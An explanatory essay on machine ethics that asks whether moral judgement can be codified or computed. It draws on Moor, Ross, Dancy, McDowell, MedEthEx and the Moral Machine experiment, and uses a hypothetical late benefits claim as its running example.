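# Human oversight of AI and whether ethics can be reduced to algorithms

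## What it would mean to reduce ethics to an algorithm

Machine ethics is the field of philosophy and computer science that studies whether computers can make moral decisions, how engineers might build computers that do, and which decisions people should leave to them. It took shape in the 2000s, though philosophers had argued over its central questions since at least the 1970s. Those questions are now practical because banks and public agencies use software to flag fraud, rank applicants and refuse claims, and chatbots answer moral questions from the public.

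A common objection in discussions of the subject is that ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm. Wendell Wallach, a bioethics lecturer at Yale, wrote in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that "one cannot reduce ethics to a simple algorithm." He argued that a machine trying to work out the greatest good for the greatest number would need vast knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and that the calculation would overwhelm it. Other people use almost the same words to mean that morality has no rules, that a computer does not understand what it is doing, or that no computer should have power over people. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

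### Algorithms, functions and machines that learn

An algorithm is a finite procedure for turning inputs into outputs, stated exactly enough for a machine to carry out. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the rule in a hypothetical benefits system that refuses every claim filed after 30 days. If a claimant files on day 43 because her child was in hospital, the form has no field for her reason. The system counts the days, compares the total with 30, and refuses her claim.

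A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Functions differ from algorithms in that several algorithms can compute the same function, and some functions have no algorithm at all. The standard example is the halting problem, from mathematical logic. Every computer program either stops at some point or runs for ever, so there is a function that assigns the correct answer to each program, but no algorithm computes that function for every program. The philosopher James Moor observed in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that this result does little to support the case for human judgement, since the limit seems to apply to people as well. By analogy, a moral function maps descriptions of situations to moral verdicts, whether or not anyone can state the rule behind it.

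In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples or earn a reward, instead of writing the rule that links inputs to outputs. Moor's example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula, in which each term stood for some arrangement of pieces and squares. By playing many games, some against itself, it changed the weight of each term and improved from poor play to beating a human champion. Samuel knew of no algorithm that guaranteed even a draw, and a complete search would have involved perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves. The program still ran an algorithm, but nobody had chosen its weights by hand.

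A language model is a machine-learning system that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It computes a probability for each possible continuation, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. If someone describes the late claim to such a model, it will produce a verdict with reasons, although no programmer gave it a rule about late claims.

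### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Moral machines are usually classified by whether their rules are written or learned. In *Artificial morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and set the field a modest goal of building artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents.

A top-down designer starts from rules or a theory, such as the Ten Commandments, the utilitarian maxim or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and programs the machine to apply them. In the benefits office, the designer might start from an amended rule to refuse claims after 30 days unless the claimant or her child was in hospital. Officials can read such a rule, and a claimant can contest it. But good enough rules are hard to find. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, complained that the principles philosophers propose often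 recommend incompatible actions, or no action at all. An engineer can settle for a list of constraints, some absolute and some that yield to other goals. The result is what Allen and colleagues called "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits what its designers predicted, and the designers of the original 30-day rule did not predict a hospital stay.

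A bottom-up designer supplies no moral rules and lets the system learn from examples or rewards. If the benefits office trained a model on the past decisions of experienced caseworkers, the model might learn to excuse hospital stays that no manual mentions. It might also learn the caseworkers' prejudices, and a claimant might get no usable explanation of why it refused her. Allen and colleagues pointed out that childhood development, the natural model for this approach, does not reliably produce moral adults.

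Hybrid designs combine a fixed framework of values with learning that applies it to particular cases. The office could make it a rule never to reject a claim for lateness when the claimant had good cause, and then train a model to recognise good cause. Many language models are built in a similar way, since their developers train them on text and ratings and may also write principles for them to follow. Wallach doubted that even rules and learning together would be enough. He thought moral machines would also need what he called supra-rational faculties, including emotions, social acumen and embodiment in an environment.

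### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor instead classified machines by the role ethics plays in their operation. He published this typology in 2006, then restated it for philosophers in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

Ethical-impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner keep appointments. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Moor's examples were the cockpit device that warns pilots they are approaching the ground and the cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process moral information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution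 when principles conflict. Moor described them as acting from ethics, while implicit agents only act according to it. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the standard example, can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will.

The system in the benefits office has an ethical impact on every claimant it refuses. It may also be an implicit ethical agent if its designers chose the deadline to protect public money or to treat claimants equally. It is not an explicit ethical agent, because it does not represent hardship as a consideration.

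The four kinds of agent are not evenly spaced. The roboticist Alan Winfield regards the step from impact to implicit agents as small and the step to explicit agents as much bigger. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents, since full ethical agents would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the scale altogether and argues that the weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. This affects who has to answer for a refusal, because if the benefits system is not an agent, the refusal is something the office did.

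Moor called explicit ethical agents futuristic in 2007, and language models have since made the category harder to apply. Moor allowed that an explicit agent might only "act as if it had" general principles, and a model that weighs a sick child against a deadline in its answer seems to meet that condition. It is much less clear whether the model acts from ethics. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's four categories are still useful to regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

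### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that ethics can be reduced to an algorithm may be making any of these claims:

1. The codifiability claim: moral knowledge can be stated as a finite set of principles that anyone could apply without further moral judgement.
2. The computability claim: some computable procedure gives the right moral verdicts, whether or not anyone can state its principles.
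3. The judgement claim: running that procedure is itself moral judgement.
4. The legitimacy claim: it is legitimate to let the procedure decide.

A person can accept any one of them and still deny the next.

Someone who accepts the codifiability claim can still reject the 30-day rule, saying that the office wrote a bad rule and that a better one exists, with the proper exceptions included. Opponents of the claim include particularists, who hold that moral judgement does not depend on there being true general principles. They would expect any list of exceptions to handle some cases badly, such as that of a claimant whose child was in hospital for one afternoon, or one who spent the month nursing a neighbour.

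Someone can believe that ethics can be stated as principles and still doubt that its verdicts can be computed. A strict utilitarian's principle fits in one sentence, and applying it takes facts about consequences but no further moral insight. But Allen and colleagues noted that the consequences of an action are essentially limitless, which may make the verdict impossible to compute in practice. Conversely, a trained model might give the right verdicts using billions of numerical weights that nobody could restate as principles for a caseworker to follow.

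The late claim fails the computability test because a function gives only one output for each input. The system receives the number 43 both for the mother whose child was in hospital and for a claimant who forgot, so any algorithm the office installed would have to treat them alike. If they deserve different verdicts, the system is wrong about at least one of them. To tell them apart, the office needs a new field on the form rather than a better moral theory. Whether some procedure could handle this case and the next unexpected one becomes a serious question only once the input includes the hospital stay.

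Moor thought the lack of a moral algorithm was a weak objection to giving robots a procedure for acting ethically. He granted that no algorithm tells people exactly what to do in every situation. But people still act well, and he saw no reason why a robot could not have a procedure equivalent to the one they use. Computers often produce acceptable answers where no algorithm yields the best one, as Samuel's program did in checkers. This answers the objection that a robot would need a perfect algorithm, but it does not show that people's good judgment is a procedure a computer could run, which is what critics of the computability claim doubt.

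Suppose the improved system approves the late claim. It might do so because the input showed a parent with a more urgent duty, or because the word "hospital" often appeared in approved claims in the old files. The claimant gets the same letter either way. Those who deny the judgement claim think the difference matters, because moral competence means reaching acceptable judgements for the right reasons. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes, allowed that computers might reach "correct" decisions in law or psychiatry, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

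Moor replied that an informed outsider can be perfectly competent, as a visiting physician may be, and that people can test a machine by examining its justifications. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It used more than 200 explicit rules and could explain its conclusions, and experts in a preliminary evaluation found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor's reply is a good objection to the word "always", but it works less well for a system whose stated justification may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. Gudmunsen (2023) also distinguishes responding to moral reasons from being responsible for what one does. He argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons and still not be a responsible agent, because it relies on deference, meaning that it takes its moral answers from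 others.

Moor distinguished the ability to make a decision from the legitimate power to make it. Many people could make a president's decisions, but only the president has the authority to. He later wrote that a robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Similarly, a machine that judged hardship flawlessly would have no authority over the late claim until someone gave it that authority, and the claimant might reasonably want a person to answer for the outcome. Moor did not think such preferences should always be decisive. He thought human relief work after Hurricane Katrina was so incompetent that a machine might have distributed aid more fairly.

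The one permanent limit Moor set in 1979 was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that this limit is impossible to keep because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. The 30-day rule partly supports the reply. Whoever set the deadline ranked orderly administration above the hardship of people who miss it, and the system applies that ranking each time it refuses a claim. Moor could answer that officials, not the computer, chose the ranking. That answer is harder to give when a model has learned its ranking from thousands of old files.

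People also accept decisions made by machines that they don't think use judgement. When a cash machine refuses a withdrawal above the daily limit, hardly anyone thinks it has used judgement or objects that it hasn't. Proving that machines cannot use judgement would therefore not settle which decisions they should be allowed to make.

Colin Allen, one of the philosophers who devised the top-down and bottom-up scheme, experienced something close to the late claim. Driving from Texas to California, he did not use one of his credit cards until he was almost 2,000 miles from home. Allen and colleagues recount that the company's computer classed the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account, and that a human agent removed the flag after hearing his story by telephone. Human oversight means arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. It is the usual answer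 to doubts that a machine's output amounts to moral judgement or that the machine may rightly decide. It assumes that people supply what the machine lacks, as the agent did for Allen.

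## Whether moral knowledge can be written down as principles

Much of the dispute over the codifiability claim is about its requirement that anyone could apply the principles "without further moral judgement". A benefits office could have a rule that staff must never refuse a claim for lateness when the claimant had good cause. This may well be a true moral principle, but it doesn't meet the requirement, because a caseworker needs moral judgement to recognise good cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), principles can be useful guides even when they take judgement and sensitivity to apply. Someone can therefore believe in moral principles and live by them while denying that ethics is codifiable.

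Generalists think morality is best understood through principles, and particularists disagree. Some particularists say there are no moral principles. More cautious particularists accept that there may be some, but hold that the rationality of moral thought does not depend on them, and that a perfect moral judge would need far more than principles and the ability to apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes this cautious version as perhaps the strongest defensible one.

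### Aristotle on exactness and exceptions

Aristotle warned in the *Nicomachean Ethics* against demanding more exactness than a subject allows, and held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. He also observed that young people can excel at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in a given situation. A student can learn geometry from general proofs, but practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years.

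In his discussion of law, Aristotle observes that lawmakers have to write in general terms for the usual situation, so sooner or later the wording gives the wrong result for someone. His remedy, which he called equity, was for the judge to rule as the lawmaker would have ruled if present. Such a judge would ask what whoever wrote the 30-day rule would have said about the mother who filed on day 43 because her child was in hospital. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, cites this passage to support a stronger conclusion. He argues that however subtly and thoughtfully someone writes a moral code, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically strikes that same person as wrong. The person need not have changed his mind, because no formula had captured what he thought.

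The obvious reply is to write the exception into the rule. Väyrynen points out in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that a principle against hurting people must be refined to allow for self-defence. That amendment is easy to state. Aristotle's wording supports this reply, since he says that the lawmaker would have put the correction into the law if he had known of the case.

Particularists answer that exceptions have exceptions. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), although they argue against particularism. Someone learns that an action involves breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. The rule "keep your promises unless breaking one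 would save a life" would therefore need another clause, and there would be no particular reason to think that clause was the last. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* treats the experience of repeatedly finding such exceptions as the chief motivation for the view. But this is an inference from failed attempts to write a complete rule, and even a very long list of exceptions is finite.

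Generalists can try to cover all remaining exceptions with a single clause. Richard Holton proposes that sound principles contain a hidden "and that's it", so that if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The clause means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions, which excludes lying to a murderer about where his victim is and bluffing in a game that involves deception. Both proposals may yield true principles, but only someone who can tell whether anything else in the situation matters can apply them, so they don't make ethics codifiable. Holton thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

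### Ross's unranked duties

In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a short list of duties and explained most exceptions as conflicts between them. The list included keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude, benefiting others and not harming them. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each always counts in favour of an action but does not always prevail. If a man who has promised to meet a friend passes a road accident on the way, he should stop and help the victims. His promise still counts, so he owes his friend an explanation and perhaps some amends.

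Ross did not rank the duties. For him, a person should break a casual promise to help at a serious accident, but should not break a solemn promise to do a stranger a small favour. He did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes him as a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty. His particularism about overall duty is enough to deny the codifiability claim. On his view, a benefits manual that listed "treat claimants equally" and "relieve hardship" would be correct, but no one could work out from it what to do about day 43.

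A critic of Ross could supply the missing ranking, or a set of rankings for different types of situation. McDowell answers that nobody can lay down such rankings in advance for every predicament that life may bring. But he derives this claim from his view that morality is uncodifiable, so it gives no independent support to that view. People can investigate whether a ranking exists for some limited type of situation, as the designers of MedEthEx, described below, did.

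### Dancy's holism of reasons

Ross assumed that each of his duties always counts in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to develop particularism, denies this. His view, holism about reasons, is that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against an action in another, or not count at all. For example, a remark's being funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet.

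Dancy's other examples are closer to Ross's list. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts two. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it. Dancy also thinks that the pain a father causes his daughter by removing a pin from her heel does not count against the action if he has no painless way to do it.

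Dancy distinguishes a reason from the surrounding facts that affect it. A defeater cancels a reason, and an intensifier strengthens it. An enabler allows it to operate, as a receptive audience does for a joke. A reason that is outweighed keeps some force, as a promise does when an accident takes priority over it, but a cancelled reason has none. Dancy thinks, for example, that having borrowed a book gives the reader no reason at all to return it to someone who stole it. Some generalists respond by including all these facts in the reason. On this view, the real reason to return the book is that the reader borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that always counts in favor of returning it. One worry is that reasons then become so detailed that the same one hardly ever appears twice.

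Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply more simply that holism is compatible with principles, because principles can describe how reasons vary. "Having borrowed a book is a reason to return it, unless the lender stole it" is a principle under which the same fact is a reason in one case and not in another. A programmer could write it in a few lines. They also point to Kant, a committed generalist, who on their reading thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when it is consistent with the moral law. A torturer's enjoyment would then be no reason to let him continue. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are also willing to accept that reasons vary in this way, but they reject the conclusion that there are no general principles.

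Dancy answered that if holism is true, any principles that survive are "cosmic accidents". He argued that even if somebody compiled a complete list of conditions, nothing in the nature of reasons would explain why it was complete, and that it would be odd to build moral philosophy around searching for a coincidence. McKeever and Ridge replied that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were non-malicious pleasure, pleasure would count differently depending on whether it was malicious, and the principle describing this would not be an accident. The exchange does not settle whether the conditions on moral reasons are finite in number.

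McKeever and Ridge argue that moral knowledge can be written down as principles. A person of practical wisdom reliably reaches the right verdict in new situations. They think she could do this only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and if defeaters and enablers affect them in regular ways. Her reliability would then presuppose a full set of exceptionless principles, even if she could not recite them. Critics reply that this exaggerates how reliable wise people are. A moral skill may cover a wide range of situations and still fail in an utterly new one, and people gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles. Particularists can also explain how experience helps. According to Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy allows a principle to serve as a "reminder" of the sort of importance that a feature can have. For example, a caseworker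 who remembers that hospital stays have mattered before will know to look at a hospital stay in a new case.

### McDowell on consistency without a formula

Many of these replies rest on the assumption that anyone who judges cases consistently must be following some rule, whether or not she can state it. If so, codifying ethics would only require finding that rule. McDowell discusses rules mainly to remove this assumption, which he calls a prejudice about rationality.

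McDowell starts from what a kind person knows. She is sensitive to other people's feelings, but she must also be able to tell when the important fact is instead that someone has a right. Suppose she is due at a pleasant party and learns that a friend is in trouble and open to being comforted. She could dwell on either fact, but she shows her character by seeing her friend's trouble as the salient fact, the one that matters here, and going to the friend. McDowell thinks that for a virtuous person the friend's trouble silences the attraction of the party, so that for the moment the party gives her no reason to go at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

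If this perception came from a hidden rule, that rule could in principle be written out. McDowell uses an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's to question whether even arithmetic works that way. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. After 1000 he continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His answers up to 1000 fit both the usual rule and his strange one, since they are only a finite part of an infinite series. His saying "I'm adding 2 each time" also fits both.

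McDowell, following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, says that people's confidence about the next number in a series rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. Supposing that people have a mental mechanism that guarantees the right continuation gives no extra ground for confidence, because the only evidence for the mechanism is the finite stretch of behaviour already observed. McDowell does not conclude from this that people should worry about the next number.

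He then applies this to moral disagreements in which one person has no arguments left and can only say, "But don't you see?" McDowell rejects the prejudice's implication that either a universal formula could settle the matter or there is no correct answer to see. Continuing a number series also depends on a shared sense of similarity, and nobody infers that there is no correct next number. So dependence on such a sense does not show that a moral judgement is arbitrary.

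This is a good defence of moral judgement against the charge that it must be either rule-governed or irrational, but a much weaker argument that moral rules cannot be written down. "Add 2" is a complete and usable rule that calculators follow, despite everything Wittgenstein said about the pupil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry: if the argument makes particularism true wherever people apply concepts, it no longer identifies anything distinctive about morality. The comparison with perception doesn't settle the matter either, because, as McKeever and Ridge observe, fluent speakers can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules. McDowell's case that morality, unlike adding 2, cannot be codified still rests on his prediction that any code would give some answers its own author thought were wrong. He says codification should seem "quite implausible"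 to an unprejudiced eye.

### The pattern argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right actions must share a descriptive pattern, which gives a code something to capture. People learn words such as "right" and "cruel" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right actions had no descriptive pattern in common, a learner who had memorised the verdicts on old cases could still only guess at the verdict on a new one.

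The argument is aimed at particularists who think that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the actions to which a moral word applies have no natural feature in common. In *Naturalism and Normativity*, David McNaughton and Rawling use tin openers to explain how this could be so. Every tin opener is a physical object, but grouping them together makes no sense in terms of physics. People recognize the group easily because they know what tin openers are for. Similarly, a person who understands cruelty may see what a taunt and a pointed silence have in common, while someone who had only a description of the sounds and movements could not. Peter Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) also defends a limited version of the view, against the charge that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are.

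McDowell had already considered how a pupil who is shown what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, can go on to act correctly in new ones. He agrees that this is remarkable, but argues that it would be no less remarkable if the pupil had grasped a universal formula, because she would have had to guess it from the same few instances, although no one can state it. He prefers to say that human beings share enough of their nature and way of life for a little instruction to change which similarities they notice.

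The pattern argument is a problem for anyone who denies that there is any pattern at all. McDowell explains the pupil's success by what she shares with her teacher, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith can still ask what they are both responding to in the world. Codifiability, however, also requires that someone be able to state the pattern in terms that another person could apply without moral judgement, and people recognise many things, such as a friend's face, by patterns they could never put into words.

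### MedEthEx, a system that learned a principle

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson tried to supply the decision procedure that Ross had left out, for one type of case. With their colleague Chris Armen they built a program, MedEthEx, which the three described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). They had begun by programming a form of utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They then turned to Ross's idea that we have several duties, which can conflict, and to medicine, where ethicists had discussed enough actual cases for some consensus to emerge.

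MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm to the patient (nonmaleficence) and doing the patient good (beneficence). Each action gets a whole-number score from −2 to +2 for how far it violates or satisfies each duty.

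Imagine a patient who refuses an antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him without it. A relative of his died soon after taking some medicine, and he now believes that all medicine is deadly. An illustrative scoring would be:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

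Trying again gets −1 for autonomy because it questions the patient's decision without overriding it. Accepting it gets +1 instead of +2 because a decision based on this fear is not fully autonomous.

The program learned from cases of this kind by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit every positive example and no negative one. Ethicists judged which action was right in each training case, and the program searched for conditions on the differences between the scores that held whenever the ethicists preferred an action and failed when they did not. The rule it found was to challenge the refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

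Under the rule, the worker should try again with the frightened patient. If he had refused the same antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief, and someone had scored his decision as fully autonomous, the worker should accept it, although the patient would probably die. The dilemma allowed 18 combinations of the three duties, and Anderson and colleagues report that four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

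This is a small but real success for generalists. Ross left conflicts between these duties to judgement, and the program extracted a rule for resolving them that a nurse could remember and a critic could dispute. But a table with 18 rows could have held every verdict the system could give, and people had made most of the moral judgements before the program ran. The designers selected three duties, leaving out what the patient owes his family, for example, and reduced the worker's options to two. Ethicists decided which training verdicts were correct. Someone also has to score each new patient, and the whole disagreement may be over those scores. Two thoughtful doctors might disagree about whether a terror of medicine makes a refusal less autonomous than a religious prohibition does, but the program takes the answer as an input, a 1 or a 2.

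A particularist can say that whoever assigned the numbers had already done what McDowell calls seeing the salient facts. A generalist can reply that scoring could have its own rules, such as a test for whether a patient's belief about medicine is false and whether the patient would give it up if shown the evidence. That might work for the frightened patient. It would also lower the autonomy score of many religious patients, and someone would have to judge whether that was acceptable.

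Later designers have tried to handle more kinds of cases. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. They too had to choose an ethical basis for the system as well as a machine-learning model, and they explain that choosing the ethical basis is difficult.

### The late claim and the trained network

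A generalist in the benefits office would start by listing what counts as good cause for missing the 30-day deadline: a hospital stay of at least three nights, a death in the household, a postal strike. With this list, the office could decide most late claims and treat like cases alike, and claimants would know which reasons counted. When the claimant who had spent the month nursing a neighbour appealed, the office would add caring for others to the list.

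A particularist would expect the next case to cause trouble too. Even the hospital stay does not always count in the claimant's favour. If the benefit pays parents only for weeks in which they look after a sick child at home, the stay excuses the delay but is also a reason not to pay for the weeks it covers. The generalist can write that down too. But neither of them can replace "good cause" with a list and be confident that it is complete, and if they keep the phrase, someone still has to judge what it covers. Scoring claims as MedEthEx scores refusals would not remove the need for judgement, because a caseworker would have to decide whether one afternoon in hospital was a 1 or a 2.

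The arguments make it unlikely that anyone will write a complete moral code, because the best-defended principles rely on phrases such as "under normal conditions", but they don't prove that such a code is impossible. A usable code may well exist for a narrow field where people agree on what the inputs are and how to score them.

Even if the case against codifiability succeeds, it does not refute the computability thesis, which requires only that some computable procedure give the right verdicts. A trained neural network is a computable procedure, but it does not work by applying principles that anyone has stated. The effect of one input on its output can depend on all the others, so it can count a hospital stay in favour of one claim and against another, much as Dancy's holism requires. It also does not need a fixed ranking of duties.

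Some particularists may hold a stronger view. The philosopher Selim Berker attributes to them the claim that the function from the reasons in a situation to the overall verdict cannot be finitely expressed. Taken literally, this would rule out networks as well as rulebooks, because a network is also a finite expression, even if a caseworker could not read it as a set of principles. But the difficulty of writing a complete moral code is not evidence for this view, since computers can recognise faces even though people cannot write down complete instructions for doing so.

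## Whether there is a moral function and whether a machine could compute it

Any program that gives a verdict on every late claim computes some function from claims to verdicts, even if it refuses them all. The computability thesis is that some program computes the right function. This assumes that there are right verdicts, and philosophers disagree about what makes a moral verdict right, or whether anything does.

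### What would make a verdict right

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, there is a moral function for a machine to compute, and a whole society can be mistaken about its outputs. Recorded human judgements are then evidence about the function, and this evidence is stronger when the judges are well informed and weaker when they stand to gain from the answer.

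Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever would result from a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) mentions two versions. John Rawls looks for principles that everyone would agree to, and T. M. Scanlon looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Neither procedure is an algorithm, because someone has to judge which rejections are reasonable.

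Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of some society or person. If so, there is either a separate moral function for each set of standards or one function that takes the standards as an extra input. A programmer would have to decide which standards apply when an official from one community judges a claimant from another.

Expressivists think moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing facts. On the simplest version, there is no right output for a program to match. More recent expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, think people can properly call moral claims true, but that they endorse the claims by doing so. On this view, a programmer who calls her system's verdicts correct is taking a moral position.

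Suppose someone in 1800 had trained a network on the moral judgements of slaveholders, and it predicted their answers about slavery perfectly. A realist can say the network was wrong every time it approved of slavery. A constructivist can say the same, because enslaved people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted slavery. An expressivist who condemns slavery will also call those verdicts wrong. A relativist could call them correct by the slaveholders' standards, but she can still allow that people misapply their own standards when the right answer would cost them money. So none of these views implies that a verdict is right merely because it matches the recorded judgements.

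### Combining people's judgements

Even if a designer decides to follow people's judgements, she has to combine them when they conflict. Imagine that a hospital has too few beds and asks its community to choose between three policies: treat the sickest first (A), treat the youngest first (B), or hold a lottery (C). The community divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
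|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sickest first | Youngest first | Lottery |
| 2 | Youngest first | Lottery | Sickest first |
| 3 | Lottery | Sickest first | Youngest first |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. If the chair holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, the lottery, C wins. She can get any result she likes by choosing which pair to start with.

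Other voting rules avoid the circle but have their own problems. Giving two points for each first choice and one for each second choice produces a three-way tie here. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, including that no single person dictates the result and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

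A computer can run any of these voting rules in a fraction of a second. Justifying the choice of rule is harder, because the same judgements can give different verdicts under different rules.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Perhaps the largest attempt to collect moral judgements for use by machines was the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors chose which of two outcomes the car should bring about in an unavoidable crash. In an example from Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, one group at risk is three elderly people crossing the street, and the other is two adults and a child in the car. The site randomly varied the people's features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choices.

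About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made some 40 million decisions. Overall, they preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the southern one included much of Latin America. The preference for the young was much weaker in the eastern cluster than in the southern one. According to MIT News, the researchers found no differences this large by age, education, income, politics or religion.

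These figures measure forced choices by people who happened to visit a website. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that when other researchers added a neutral option to similar dilemmas, a significant proportion of participants chose it. Some of the recorded preference for the young may therefore come from people who would have preferred not to choose by age.

The results also conflicted with official policy. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) cites a German government commission's guidelines on automated driving, which forbid cars from choosing between victims based on personal features such as age. The survey cannot show whether the commission or the public was right.

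According to LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, Awad has said that the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. But a later proposal used the data to automate decisions. LaCroix objects that anyone who tests a machine against such data is using a survey as a proxy for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) calls this sort of inference a naturalistic fallacy, because it derives how a machine ought to act from facts about what people prefer. One could defend the inference by arguing that satisfying preferences maximises utility and that morality requires maximising utility, but this relies on a contested moral theory that the survey does not support. Respondents may also have been expressing prejudices without considering anyone's utility. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related point that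 preferences can be ill-informed or a product of oppression.

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed automating decisions by inferring a set of weights for each participant, one for each feature of a dilemma, and averaging them across the population. The car would use the averages to score its options and take the highest-scoring one. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines whether this is fair to minorities. Suppose 60% of people give youth a weight of +1 and the other 40% give it −1. The average is +0.2, so when two people differ only in age, the car always spares the younger one, and the preference of the 40% never prevails. Using separate averages for each region would help some minorities, but *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that regional versions may lead to moral relativism.

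Surveys are still useful to a regulator who wants rules that the public will accept, and Awad and colleagues offered their results partly as a contribution to "socially acceptable principles". Public acceptance bears on whether a rule is legitimate, but a legitimate rule can still be a bad one.

### Values without a common scale

Averaging weights also assumes that a single score can express everything that matters. Many philosophers doubt this because they think some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives liberty and equality as an example. It distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable options, such as a career in law and one in philosophy, where neither seems at least as good as the other.

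Being unable to choose between the two careers may not mean that they are equally good. A common test is to improve one of them slightly. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. Many people who cannot choose between the careers would still be unable to choose with the extra £500, which suggests that the careers were not equal.

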